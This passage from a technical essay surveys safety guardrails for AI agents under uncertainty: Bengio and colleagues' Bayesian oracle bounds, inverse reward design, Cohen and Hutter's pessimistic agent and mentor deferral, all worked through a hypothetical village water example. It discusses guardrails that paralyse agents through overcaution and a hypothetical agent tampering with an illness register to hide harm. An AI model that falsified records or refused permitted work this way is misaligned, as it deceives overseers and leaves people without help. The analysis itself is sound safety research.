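Averaging the probability of harm avoids this problem. A probability can't be greater than one, so a theory with a credence of 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to the average. But the average treats one death and a million deaths alike. Designers could instead cap how bad any outcome can be, or drop theories below some credence, but they would have to choose the cap or cutoff.

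### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Some moral theories contain absolute prohibitions, such as never killing an innocent person whatever the benefit. These theories are hard to include in a weighted average, because an act they treat as infinitely bad outweighs everything else at any credence above zero. They also have a problem with risk, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. A theory that forbids only acts that are certain to kill permits very dangerous ones, while a theory that forbids any risk of killing rules out ordinary activities such as driving.

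The natural compromise is to forbid acts whose risk of harm exceeds some threshold, but then the verdicts on individual acts may conflict with the verdict on doing them together. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and two acts each carry an independent 0.04 risk of killing someone. The theory permits each act alone but forbids doing both, because the combined risk is about 0.078. It isn't clear what someone with good reason to do both should do.

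In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes absolute constraints for AI systems and tries to make them workable under risk. His system calculates how much each action is expected to violate its duties and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number. It then picks the action with the smallest rounded violation and uses expected value to break ties. Barrington takes the set of duties as given, but the village's averages can stand in for expected violations. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, they are 0 for repair, 0.1 for treatment, 0.3 for waiting and 0.4 for the dam, so the system would repair the pipes. If repair were impossible, it would treat the water, whereas the averaging rule with a threshold of 0.05 would reject every remaining option.

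Rounding also avoids some of the faults of a fixed threshold. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people amounts to a thousand expected deaths, which does not. If two options carry risks of 0.100 and 0.101, both round to 0.1, and the agent chooses the more beneficial one. There is still a jump wherever the rounded value changes. Barrington accepts this because a system that always let benefits justify extra risk would be maximising expected value. But since he rounds expectations, a theory with a tiny credence and enormous predicted losses can still outweigh the others.

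The system could also split an act that is certain to kill someone into a hundred steps, each with a 0.01 chance of causing the death, so that the risk of each step rounds to zero. Barrington suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken risks. This prevents the splitting, but it can gradually bring the paralysis back. If an agent's total lifetime risk were limited to 0.05 and each action carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, it would have to stop after about 500 actions.

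Barrington's strongest argument for constraints applies to extreme acts. If an AI system sets out to kill millions of innocent people, it might have correctly calculated that this is for the best, but it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with its goals. A veto on such acts adds almost no restriction, because almost every serious theory of harm already forbids them. This argument doesn't help with T3 and the pipes. He also warns that the prohibition has to be well worded, since a system that may not kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

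### An early experiment with a cautious robot

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a simple agent that had to act on a posterior over what its designer wanted. A designer writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, with certain situations in mind. Normally the robot takes this formula literally. In inverse reward design, the robot treats it as evidence about the true reward function, and it assumes only that the formula leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer was thinking of. Roughly, the posterior is

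$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $w$ is a possible true reward function, $\tilde w$ the one the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ describes how a robot that follows $\tilde w$ behaves there, $\beta$ is how competent the robot takes the designer to be, and $Z(w)$ is a correction that makes different reward functions comparable.

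"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map had dirt, grass and a target, and the designer's reward function rewarded reaching the target and penalised walking on grass. The test maps were also 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten about. Nothing in training showed whether lava was good or bad, so reward functions that penalised it were as probable as ones that did not. The robot drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst case among them, which is maximin applied to a sampled set of plausible reward functions.

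A robot that took the formula literally often walked into the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it in the simple versions and did almost as well when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer's formula relied on a classifier that had learned only the familiar types of ground. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. It was harder for the cautious robot to infer the designer's wishes, because it had to do so from behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

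The paper's appendix explains why the robot did not simply average the reward functions. Maximising expected reward over the posterior gives the same plan as using the average reward function, so the robot's uncertainty would make no difference to its behaviour. But the result of planning for the worst case depends on what counts as zero. If the designers give one action a score of zero under every reward function, the robot will choose it unless some alternative is better under all of them. The designers' choice of zero point therefore makes the robot follow Bewley's rule.

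The village shows the same effect. On the original figures, maximin picks repair. If the agent first subtracts the harm from waiting under each theory, the worst-case harm is 0 for waiting and 0.25 for repair, so maximin picks waiting. In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the score of the robot's starting position to zero, which makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. They got better results by using the typical behaviour from training as the zero point. They suspected that this worked because the test maps were similar to the training map, and expected the right zero point to vary from case to case.

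They also report that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. In this very small world, the robot has no evidence about gold or lava, so the same method that protects it from lava makes it overcautious about gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function, and the experiments used only simple linear reward functions.

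Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask its designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds such questions into the method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines them with cautious planning and lists several ways to be cautious, including worst-case planning, either for each state or for a whole route, and comparison with a baseline. Designers must still choose among these, and as the village example shows, that choice can determine whether the agent acts.

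## Can evidence rule out enough theories for the agent to act?

If evidence lowered the posterior of T3 (lasting change) far enough, the village's agent could drop T3 from its plausible set and repair the pipes. But an agent that drops theories too readily may drop the true one, and then the argument for safety fails. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024, revised 2025) contains two theorems about when an agent can safely stop considering a theory, one for independent data and one that also covers data that depend on earlier data.

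### When observations are independent

The simpler theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution, like repeated tosses of one coin. It also assumes that no two theories make exactly the same predictions and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, the true theory's posterior tends to one as the data accumulate, a result that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Doob. After some number of observations, the true theory's posterior is therefore higher than every rival's and stays higher.

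The guardrail based on this theorem looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. Write $w(\tau)$ for a theory's posterior and $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm it gives to an action. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $w(\tau)h(\tau)$, and rejects the action if $h(\tilde\tau)$ is above the threshold. Once the true theory is in the lead,

$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

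The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the guardrail can't underestimate the real risk.

This guardrail uses the product only to pick a theory, whereas Bengio's original formula compares the product with the threshold. For pipe repair, the products are 0.012 for T1 (injury), 0.009 for T2 (overriding agreement) and 0.025 for T3. The guardrail picks T3, uses T3's probability of 0.25 and rejects the repair. It would allow the repair only if T3's posterior fell to about 0.05, assuming the ratio between the posteriors of T1 and T2 stayed the same.

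This guardrail can make an action harder to permit when it becomes safer under some theories, even though the added safety should make it easier to accept. Suppose better tools made pipe repair 100 times safer under T1 and T2 but left the same scar on the riverbank. The products for T1 and T2 would shrink, so T3 would have the largest product until its posterior fell to about 0.0005. If the repair carried no risk under T1 and T2, the guardrail would block it as long as T3's posterior was above zero.

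The theorem also doesn't specify how many observations the agent needs. On average, each observation raises the natural logarithm of the odds for the true theory over a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose 2 per cent of households fall ill after a repair, as the true theory predicts, while a rival predicts 4 per cent. Each household then raises the log odds by about 0.006 on average, so it takes about 1,100 households to shift the odds by a factor of 1,000.

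Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its observations aren't repeated draws from one distribution.

### When observations depend on each other

Without independence, the true theory may never take the lead. The general theorem relies on a weaker fact, which is that the true theory is unlikely ever to fall very far. The guardrail works as follows:

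1. Rank the theories by posterior, highest first.
2. Divide each theory's posterior by the total for that theory and all those above it. This is its share.
3. Keep every theory whose share is at least $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
4. Reject an action if any theory that remains gives it a probability of harm above the threshold.

With $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ for the ranked theories, the plausible set is

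$$S_\alpha = \Big\{\tau_n : w(\tau_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\tau_m)\Big\}.$$

No theory has a larger share than one ranked above it, so the agent always keeps the top part of the list. With $\alpha = 1$ it keeps a single theory, and with a smaller $\alpha$ it keeps more. This rule provides the cutoff for plausibility that Bengio's original post did not specify.

The theorem applies if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is at least as high as the true probability for every action at every moment. The agent can therefore check as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee.

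The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, $1/w(\tau^*)$, which rises when the true theory does badly. If the data really come from the true theory, the expected value of this quantity after the next observation $z$ is

$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_\tau w(\tau)\,P_\tau(z)}{w(\tau^*)\,P_{\tau^*}(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\tau^*)}.$$

The factors $P_{\tau^*}(z)$ cancel, and the remaining numerators add up to at most one. So the reciprocal is never expected to rise, and Ville's inequality then gives the limit described earlier. For example, the true theory's posterior has at most a one in 20 chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. If it never falls that far and $\alpha$ is below that level, the true theory stays in the set, because its share can't be smaller than its posterior.

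Bengio and colleagues give an example showing that no better limit holds in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while its only rival gives it a probability of 1. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0005, a twentieth of its prior. If the two theories make the same predictions about all later observations, the posterior stays there forever.

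*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an earlier rule, which keeps the smallest group of theories whose posteriors add up to more than a chosen fraction. In the village, a fraction of 0.85 keeps T1 and T2, and 0.95 adds T3. By the same reasoning about the true theory's posterior, if each theory had a prior of one third, the agent would need a fraction of at least 0.983 to be 95 per cent sure of keeping the true one, so T3 would stay.

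### The village in numbers

The posteriors in the village are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the shares are 1 for T1, 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 for T2 and 0.10 for T3. The table shows what the agent can do for several values of $\alpha$, and how confident it can be, by the theorem, that it never underestimates a risk.

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | What the rule allows | Confidence if the true theory's prior was 1/3 | Confidence if it was 0.9 |
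|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | T1 | treatment and repair | none | under 56% |
| 0.20 | T1, T2 | repair | under 40% | under 78% |
| 0.11 | T1, T2 | repair | under 67% | under 88% |
| 0.016 | T1, T2, T3 | nothing | 95% | 98% |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the agent drops T3 and repairs the pipes, but the guarantee would hold with less than 78 per cent confidence even if the agent had started out 90 per cent sure of the true theory. If each theory began with a prior of one third, 95 per cent confidence would require $\alpha$ below 0.017, and T3 would then stay in the set and block the repair.

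On these posteriors, the agent cannot both drop T3 and have 95 per cent confidence, whatever the true theory's prior. Dropping T3 requires $\alpha$ above 0.10, but 95 per cent confidence requires $\alpha$ below 0.05 times that prior. This product is at most 0.05, because a prior cannot exceed 1.

But the condition on $\alpha$ is sufficient, not necessary. If T1 is true, an agent with $\alpha = 0.2$ keeps T1 in its set as long as T1's share stays at 0.2 or more. Even if the true theory drops out, a more cautious theory in the set may still overestimate the real risk. So the table shows only that this theorem can't guarantee a safe and useful agent here, not that such an agent is impossible.

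The agent also wouldn't need much more evidence. If each theory has a prior of one third, the agent can drop T3 at 95 per cent confidence once T3's share is below 0.017. Three further observations would be enough if each were twice as likely under both T1 and T2 as under T3. This is encouraging for any dispute where the theories predict different observations.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require a ranking. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For pipe repair with a prior of one third, this is 0.025/0.017, or about 1.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They prefer the ranked set for this reason, but say the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

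### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. Each of the 10 arms has up to ten features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features are rewarded, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, each of which is a theory. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of one.

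The bandit explodes and ends the episode if any reward exceeds a limit roughly equal to the best arm's average reward. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several thresholds.

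| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cheating (uses the true theory) | almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | no explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Guardrail for independent data | about as cautious as the general guardrail with a low $\alpha$ |
| General guardrail, $\alpha$ near 0 | almost every arm rejected, few explosions and little reward |
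| General guardrail, middling $\alpha$ | similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| General guardrail, $\alpha$ near 1 | few arms rejected and many explosions |

For 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values this close to zero, the guardrail rejects nearly everything.

A rough calculation shows how often a guardrail that checks every plausible theory would stop the agent at the first step. All 1,024 theories are equally probable at the start, so any $\alpha$ below about 0.001 keeps all of them, including the theory that every feature adds to the reward. The explosion limit is about 4.1. At a threshold of 0.1, an arm passes only if it has at most two features, and only about 43 per cent of episodes include such an arm. The other 57 per cent end before the agent pulls an arm. A guardrail that averages over the theories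 would allow arms with up to four features, and about 99 per cent of episodes include one.

Raising $\alpha$ avoids this but makes the initial choice of theories arbitrary. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail initially keeps ten theories, and because all 1,024 are tied, these could be any ten. The chance that the true theory is among them is about 1 per cent.

In a separate test without guardrails or explosions, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the highest estimate among the remaining theories was at least as high as the real risk. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, which supports the claim that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. But the good results came mostly from safer arms. For arms with a real risk of 0.5, where accuracy matters most for a guardrail, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate.

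The experiment favours the method in some ways, since the true theory is always on the list, the agent has enough computing power to consider every theory, and nobody disputes what counts as an explosion. So disagreement about facts alone was enough to cause paralysis. The agent also learns only by pulling arms, so a guardrail that rejects every arm prevents it from collecting the evidence that would have made some of them acceptable. An agent in the village may do better, because it can study repairs that other people have made elsewhere.

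### What the data cannot settle

Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they predict different observations. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\tau_1 \mid D)}{P(\tau_3 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_3)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \tau_1)}{P(D \mid \tau_3)}.$$

If T1 and T3 agree about everything the agent could observe, including how long the scar will last, the last factor is always one, and the ratio of their posteriors stays at the ratio of their priors, 0.6 to 0.1. If the same is true of T2, every posterior equals its prior. To be 95 per cent sure of keeping the true theory, whichever it is, the agent needs $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. T3's posterior of 0.1 is above that threshold, so T3 stays in the set and the pipes stay broken however much data the agent collects.

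The theorem for independent data excludes this case by assumption. It treats a theory as a distribution over observations, so T1 and T3 would count as the same theory. The general theorem allows two theories to make identical predictions, but then the agent has to keep both.

Sometimes the agent should keep considering a theory even when another fits the data better. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory on which harm has occurred with one on which harm has been recorded. Suppose a village clinic keeps a register of illnesses. Both theories fit the register equally well as long as it is accurate. If the agent tampers with the register, new illnesses no longer appear, and the true theory fits the data worse than its rival. An agent that trusted the best-fitting theory might then conclude that tampering prevents illness.

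With a low enough $\alpha$, the agent very probably keeps both theories for as long as the register works. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. It has to, because the guarantee depends on data from the true theory, and the data no longer come from that theory once tampering succeeds.

So a low $\alpha$ protects the agent against a corrupted record but also keeps T3 in the set. The agent can't tell from the data whether a warning is useful or spurious, because in both cases the theories agree about every observation so far. Somebody has to supply the knowledge about harm needed to decide which disagreements matter.

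People's statements about harm might help rule out theories. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues record a remark such as "that scar is harmful" as something a person said, and have the system infer separately whether it is true. This seems promising for factual claims. If a chemical is poisonous, that single fact explains measurements, research papers and complaints from many places. But people's dislike of scars would explain their remarks about the riverbank just as well as the hypothesis that scars really are harmful. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. The earlier paper also needs a process that produces data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.

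### If the true theory isn't on the list

Both theorems depend on realizability, and an example in the appendix by Bengio and colleagues shows that without it the agent may never settle on one theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only theories are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. Both theories are wrong by the same amount, so the odds between them wander at random as the tosses come in. Over an endless series of tosses, the agent keeps switching between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other, and it never learns that both are wrong.

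Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. This is only a partial fallback. In the coin example, both theories are equally close. A theory can also predict observations very well and still be wrong about harm, for example if a rare disaster has never appeared in the data. The fallback therefore doesn't restore the bound on harm, and the objection to the theorem in the draft *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is largely correct.

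The draft also points out that the proofs need a countable list of theories, meaning one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Computer programs meet this condition, but theories with a continuously adjustable number don't. For example, a pipe's failure rate could be any value between 0 and 1, and a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero. The draft calls this gap tractable in principle. For many models of this kind, statisticians can already show that the posterior gathers around the true value, which would probably be good enough for a pipe.

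A more ambitious answer is to use theories that describe only part of the world. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and compare such theories to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. For example, a partial theory might give a range for how many people a repair will injure without describing the riverbank. A partial theory can still be true, and several can be true at the same time.

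*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies agents whose hypotheses each allow a set of possible distributions. It measures how much reward they lose while learning, compared with the best result an agent could guarantee if it knew a true hypothesis and faced the worst case that hypothesis allows. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this is an easier target than the best action in the actual environment.

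*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the first working agent of a related type, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. The agent keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses and chooses actions by maximin. Its worst-case losses were lower than those of ordinary learning agents.

Partial theories weaken the realizability assumption, but they may make the agent more cautious. If a theory leaves out the riverbank and the agent must assume the worst about anything left out, the repair looks as bad as it does under T3. A more detailed theory would permit more actions, but it is also more likely to be false.

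### Would a few models do as well?

Any real system has to approximate the posterior. In the 2024 online discussion of Bengio's post, one participant argued that an ensemble, a group of models trained from different random starting points, would work about as well, because training each model is roughly the same as drawing a theory at random from the posterior. Another participant said that in 2021 very small ensembles, commonly of about four models, seemed to estimate uncertainty better than more elaborate Bayesian methods.

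The participant who favoured ensembles accepted that $N$ models can't show that a risk is far below $1/N$, and cited Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. That inequality alone gives a weaker limit, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. But if every model's risk estimate is practically zero, a sharper calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence that the posterior average is below about $3/N$. Sixty models could therefore support a threshold of 0.05 on the average, while four could support only a very loose one.

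The conservative rule needs more than an average, because the agent must find each theory that would block an action. If an ensemble of $N$ models samples from the posterior, it misses a theory with posterior $p$ with probability $(1-p)^N$. Four models miss T3 about 66 per cent of the time, and the agent then repairs the pipes. It avoids paralysis in those cases only because it happened not to consider T3, without having learned anything about it, and it would be equally likely to miss a true theory with the same posterior. The ensemble needs 29 models to find T3 with 95 per cent probability, and about 3,000 to do the same for a theory with a posterior of 0.001.

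The participant expected other problems to arise before this one. If theories such as "harm occurs whenever a human would not understand what is going on" are fairly probable, even a small ensemble may include one, and a perfect posterior certainly would. This seems right for fairly probable theories that would block the agent from acting. For improbable ones, it matters more that an ensemble only approximates sampling from the posterior. Networks with the same design and training data may all miss the same theory, and adding more of them wouldn't help much.

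### Can anyone put a limit on overcaution?

A guardrail that rejected everything would never underestimate harm, so the theorems alone don't limit overcaution. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might solve this open problem.

Some overcaution is unavoidable in a very general setting. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. It proves, for non-trivial classes of dangerous programs, that no algorithm can block every program in the class without also blocking some outside it. But the proof doesn't show how many harmless programs the guardrail must block, or whether any of them are useful. An agent could avoid the problem by running only a short list of programs that engineers have already checked.

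*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. If the stream of proposed actions is fixed, a classical result in statistics gives the exact trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. A limited number of examples can be enough to certify statistically that a guardrail is safe, but sometimes only if it blocks everything. If the agent changes its proposals in response to being blocked, data from an agent without a guardrail may no longer show this trade-off. A designer who wants to avoid paralysis therefore has to measure usefulness separately, with the guardrail running.

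Bengio's proposals have since moved both toward and away from refusal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds a reason to refuse: probabilities of harm become unreliable when the situation being considered is almost impossible, and the guardrail can then reject the question outright. But the 2026 guardrail by Bengio and colleagues replaces the most alarming plausible theory with the posterior's overall probability of harm, so a dangerous reading of "harm" raises the estimate but does not automatically block the action.

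In the village case, with waiting as the alternative, this guardrail would allow both pipe repair and water treatment, since their average probabilities of harm are 0.046 and 0.096, compared with 0.255 for waiting. A reasonably strict threshold would rule out the dam, because it more than doubles the odds of harm. So the new guardrail avoids paralysis here, although its designers had in mind cases where abstaining is safe.

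The new guardrail, like averaging in general, loses the guarantee about the true theory. Bengio and colleagues now measure safety by the posterior's estimate of harm, and leave open whether the data contain enough information for that estimate to reflect the relevant dangers.

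## Can the agent ask for help when its theories disagree?

Averaging gets the village's pipes repaired but gives up the guarantee. An agent could instead keep all its plausible theories and, whenever they disagree, hand the decision to a mentor, which is a trusted person or policy.

### Counting the questions

In the simplest case, the agent has a finite list of theories, one of which is true. Each theory gives a yes-or-no verdict on every action, and the mentor always gives the true theory's verdict. If all the theories agree about an action, the agent follows them. If they disagree, it asks the mentor and drops every theory that contradicts the answer.

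When the theories disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each answer removes at least one theory but always keeps the true one. An agent with $N$ theories therefore asks at most $N-1$ questions in total, and it never allows an action that the true theory blocks.

With the village's three theories, the limit is two questions, but one is enough to end the paralysis. Only T3 (lasting change) rules out the repair, so the agent asks the mentor about the repair. If the mentor approves, the agent drops T3 and repairs the pipes. If the mentor objects, only T3 is left, and the agent can wait because waiting is harmless under T3.

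With 1,024 theories, as in the exploding bandit, the agent needs to ask at most 1,023 questions. The number depends on how many theories each answer rules out. In the bandit, a mentor who could say whether a given feature is rewarded would identify the correct theory in ten answers. In a bad case, a gas main crosses the route of a new pipe at one of 1,024 places, and each theory puts the crossing at a different place. Every answer of "safe to dig here" rules out only one theory, so the agent may have to ask about nearly all the places.

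The theories that caused the most trouble earlier, the short ones that each block many actions, are easy to remove. A mentor can rule one out by approving any action it blocks. For example, the first approval rules out "everything is harmful". Theories with narrow exceptions take many questions to remove, but most of them are too improbable to matter.

A real mentor makes mistakes, and in the simple scheme one wrong answer permanently removes the true theory. The agent can guard against this by treating answers as evidence. Suppose the mentor gives the correct verdict nine times out of ten, whichever theory is true. Approval of the repair then lowers T3's posterior from 0.1 to about 0.012. If each theory started with a prior of one third, that is low enough for the agent to drop T3 with 95 per cent confidence under the theorem by Bengio and colleagues. No amount of data about the riverbank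 could justify dropping T3, and the mentor's answer does so only because the designers told the agent that the mentor's verdicts track real harm rather than, for example, local preferences about riverbanks.

### The price of never being wrong

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied learners of this kind in 2008 under the name "knows what it knows". Such a learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", and the aim is to limit how often it does the latter. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied a related classifier that learns from one batch of labelled examples and may then abstain. If it must never be wrong, it can answer only where every hypothesis that fits the batch gives the same answer.

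An agent that must never be wrong may almost never answer. Suppose the gas main could cross the route at any point, instead of at one of 1,024 places. However many safe spots the agent has heard about, some remaining theory puts the main under each spot it hasn't checked, so it has to ask or abstain at every new spot. If the spots come up at random, a thousand safe digs would show with 95 per cent confidence that the next dig has less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting the main. The agent can't use this evidence, because it isn't allowed even a small chance of error.

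An agent that always dug would make at most one mistake here. Most of learning theory would count that as an excellent result, because one mistake in a long series hardly affects the average. But if the mistake is hitting a gas main, it may destroy the street. A useful theory of asking for help therefore has to allow a few mistakes and limit the harm they do.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

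*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, gives the fullest design for an agent that combines worst-case reasoning with help from a mentor. The agent's theories are world-models, which predict its observations and its reward, between 0 and 1, after any history. These models don't represent harm separately, so harm matters only as lost reward.

As mentioned earlier, the agent keeps the smallest group of theories that covers more than a chosen share of the posterior. Call the share $\beta$ and the group $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case,

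$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected future reward from following the policy $\pi$ if the world-model $\nu$ is true, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is maximin over a set of plausible theories, and a higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

At every step the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act in its place:

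1. It draws one world-model at random from its posterior, and one model of the mentor's behaviour from a second posterior.
2. It calculates $X$, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
3. It calculates $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a random positive number $Z$ and defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. It also defers whenever $Y = 0$.

For example, if $X$ is 0.7, $Y$ is 0.4 and $Z$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. If some world-model in the set predicts disaster whatever the agent does, $Y$ falls towards zero and the agent defers more often. It rarely defers when all the models still in the set predict that it can manage about as well as the mentor.

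Cohen and Hutter prove three results about this agent:

- With probability 1, the value of its own policy eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the value of the mentor's policy, and it may exceed it.
- The probability that it defers goes to zero.
- For any event in a suitable complexity class (roughly, any event that a computer can recognise within certain limits of time and memory), a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make it happen for the first time.

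In symbols, the probability in the last result is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior of the true world-model and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event $E$.

### Spurious theories put to work

The proof of this last result uses the sort of theory that causes paralysis. This theory is the true world-model, altered so that the reward is zero for ever after $E$ happens. As long as $E$ has never happened, the altered model fits the data exactly as well as the true one, so its posterior stays at $c_E$ times the true model's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the altered model is always in the set, and any policy that brings about $E$ at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, hands over to the mentor.

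Every event in the class has an altered model like this, from a massacre to the first repair of a pipe. Almost all of these models are false, but the agent tolerates them because the mentor can refute them by acting. Once the mentor has repaired a pipe and the agent has received any reward above zero, the model on which repairs end all reward is refuted. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall to zero, partly so that this kind of deadlock happens only finitely often.

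The designers don't have to define the bad event. In his forum post on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" and says the designers need only an upper bound on how hard the event is to compute. Similarly, Bengio's agent needed to know a limit on the true theory's complexity, but not the theory's content.

But the theorem has limits. It concerns actions that cause the event immediately. Cohen notes that "taking an action that eventually causes $E$" is also an event, so the theorem can cover it too, but that event may be harder to compute than $E$ and fall outside the class. The protection also ends once the event first occurs, so if the mentor poisons a well, the theorem doesn't stop the agent from poisoning the next one. And the theorem doesn't assume that the mentor is safe, so we can conclude that the catastrophe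 probably never happens only if we also assume that the mentor won't cause it.

The other assumptions are familiar. The agent's countable list must include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy. The agent also needs far more computing power than anyone has, except in very simple worlds.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true world-model takes 20 bits to write down and describing the event takes ten more. For 95 per cent confidence, the agent may ignore at most 0.05 × 2⁻³⁰ of its posterior, or about one part in 21 billion. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that brought the true model's weight close to 1, the agent could ignore about one part in 20,000. This is a great improvement, but the agent would still be very cautious.

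The three results also give no time bound. The deferral probability goes to zero for every $\beta$ below 1, but this could take longer than a human lifetime, and Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting. He says it isn't clear to him how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident that it is safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, says such an agent may end up always deferring. The theorem rules that out in the limit, but not over any period that matters to the village.

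As the agent defers less, it can also do better than the mentor. In one toy example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin at every step. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns a half. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it picks heads more than half the time, because it has seen the mentor choose heads often enough to know that heads is safe and earns more.

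### When the agent has to keep asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do give rates. Their agent faces $T$ situations one after another. In each it either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all $T$ steps. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's probability and its own,

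$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $y_t$ what the agent does.

Their negative theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as $T$ grows. A regret of 1 means that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent certainly doesn't. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help will almost certainly bring about a catastrophe. The words "in general" matter because the theorem takes the worst case over payoffs and mentors. There are problems on which an agent that asks ever more rarely almost certainly fails, but it may do perfectly well on others.

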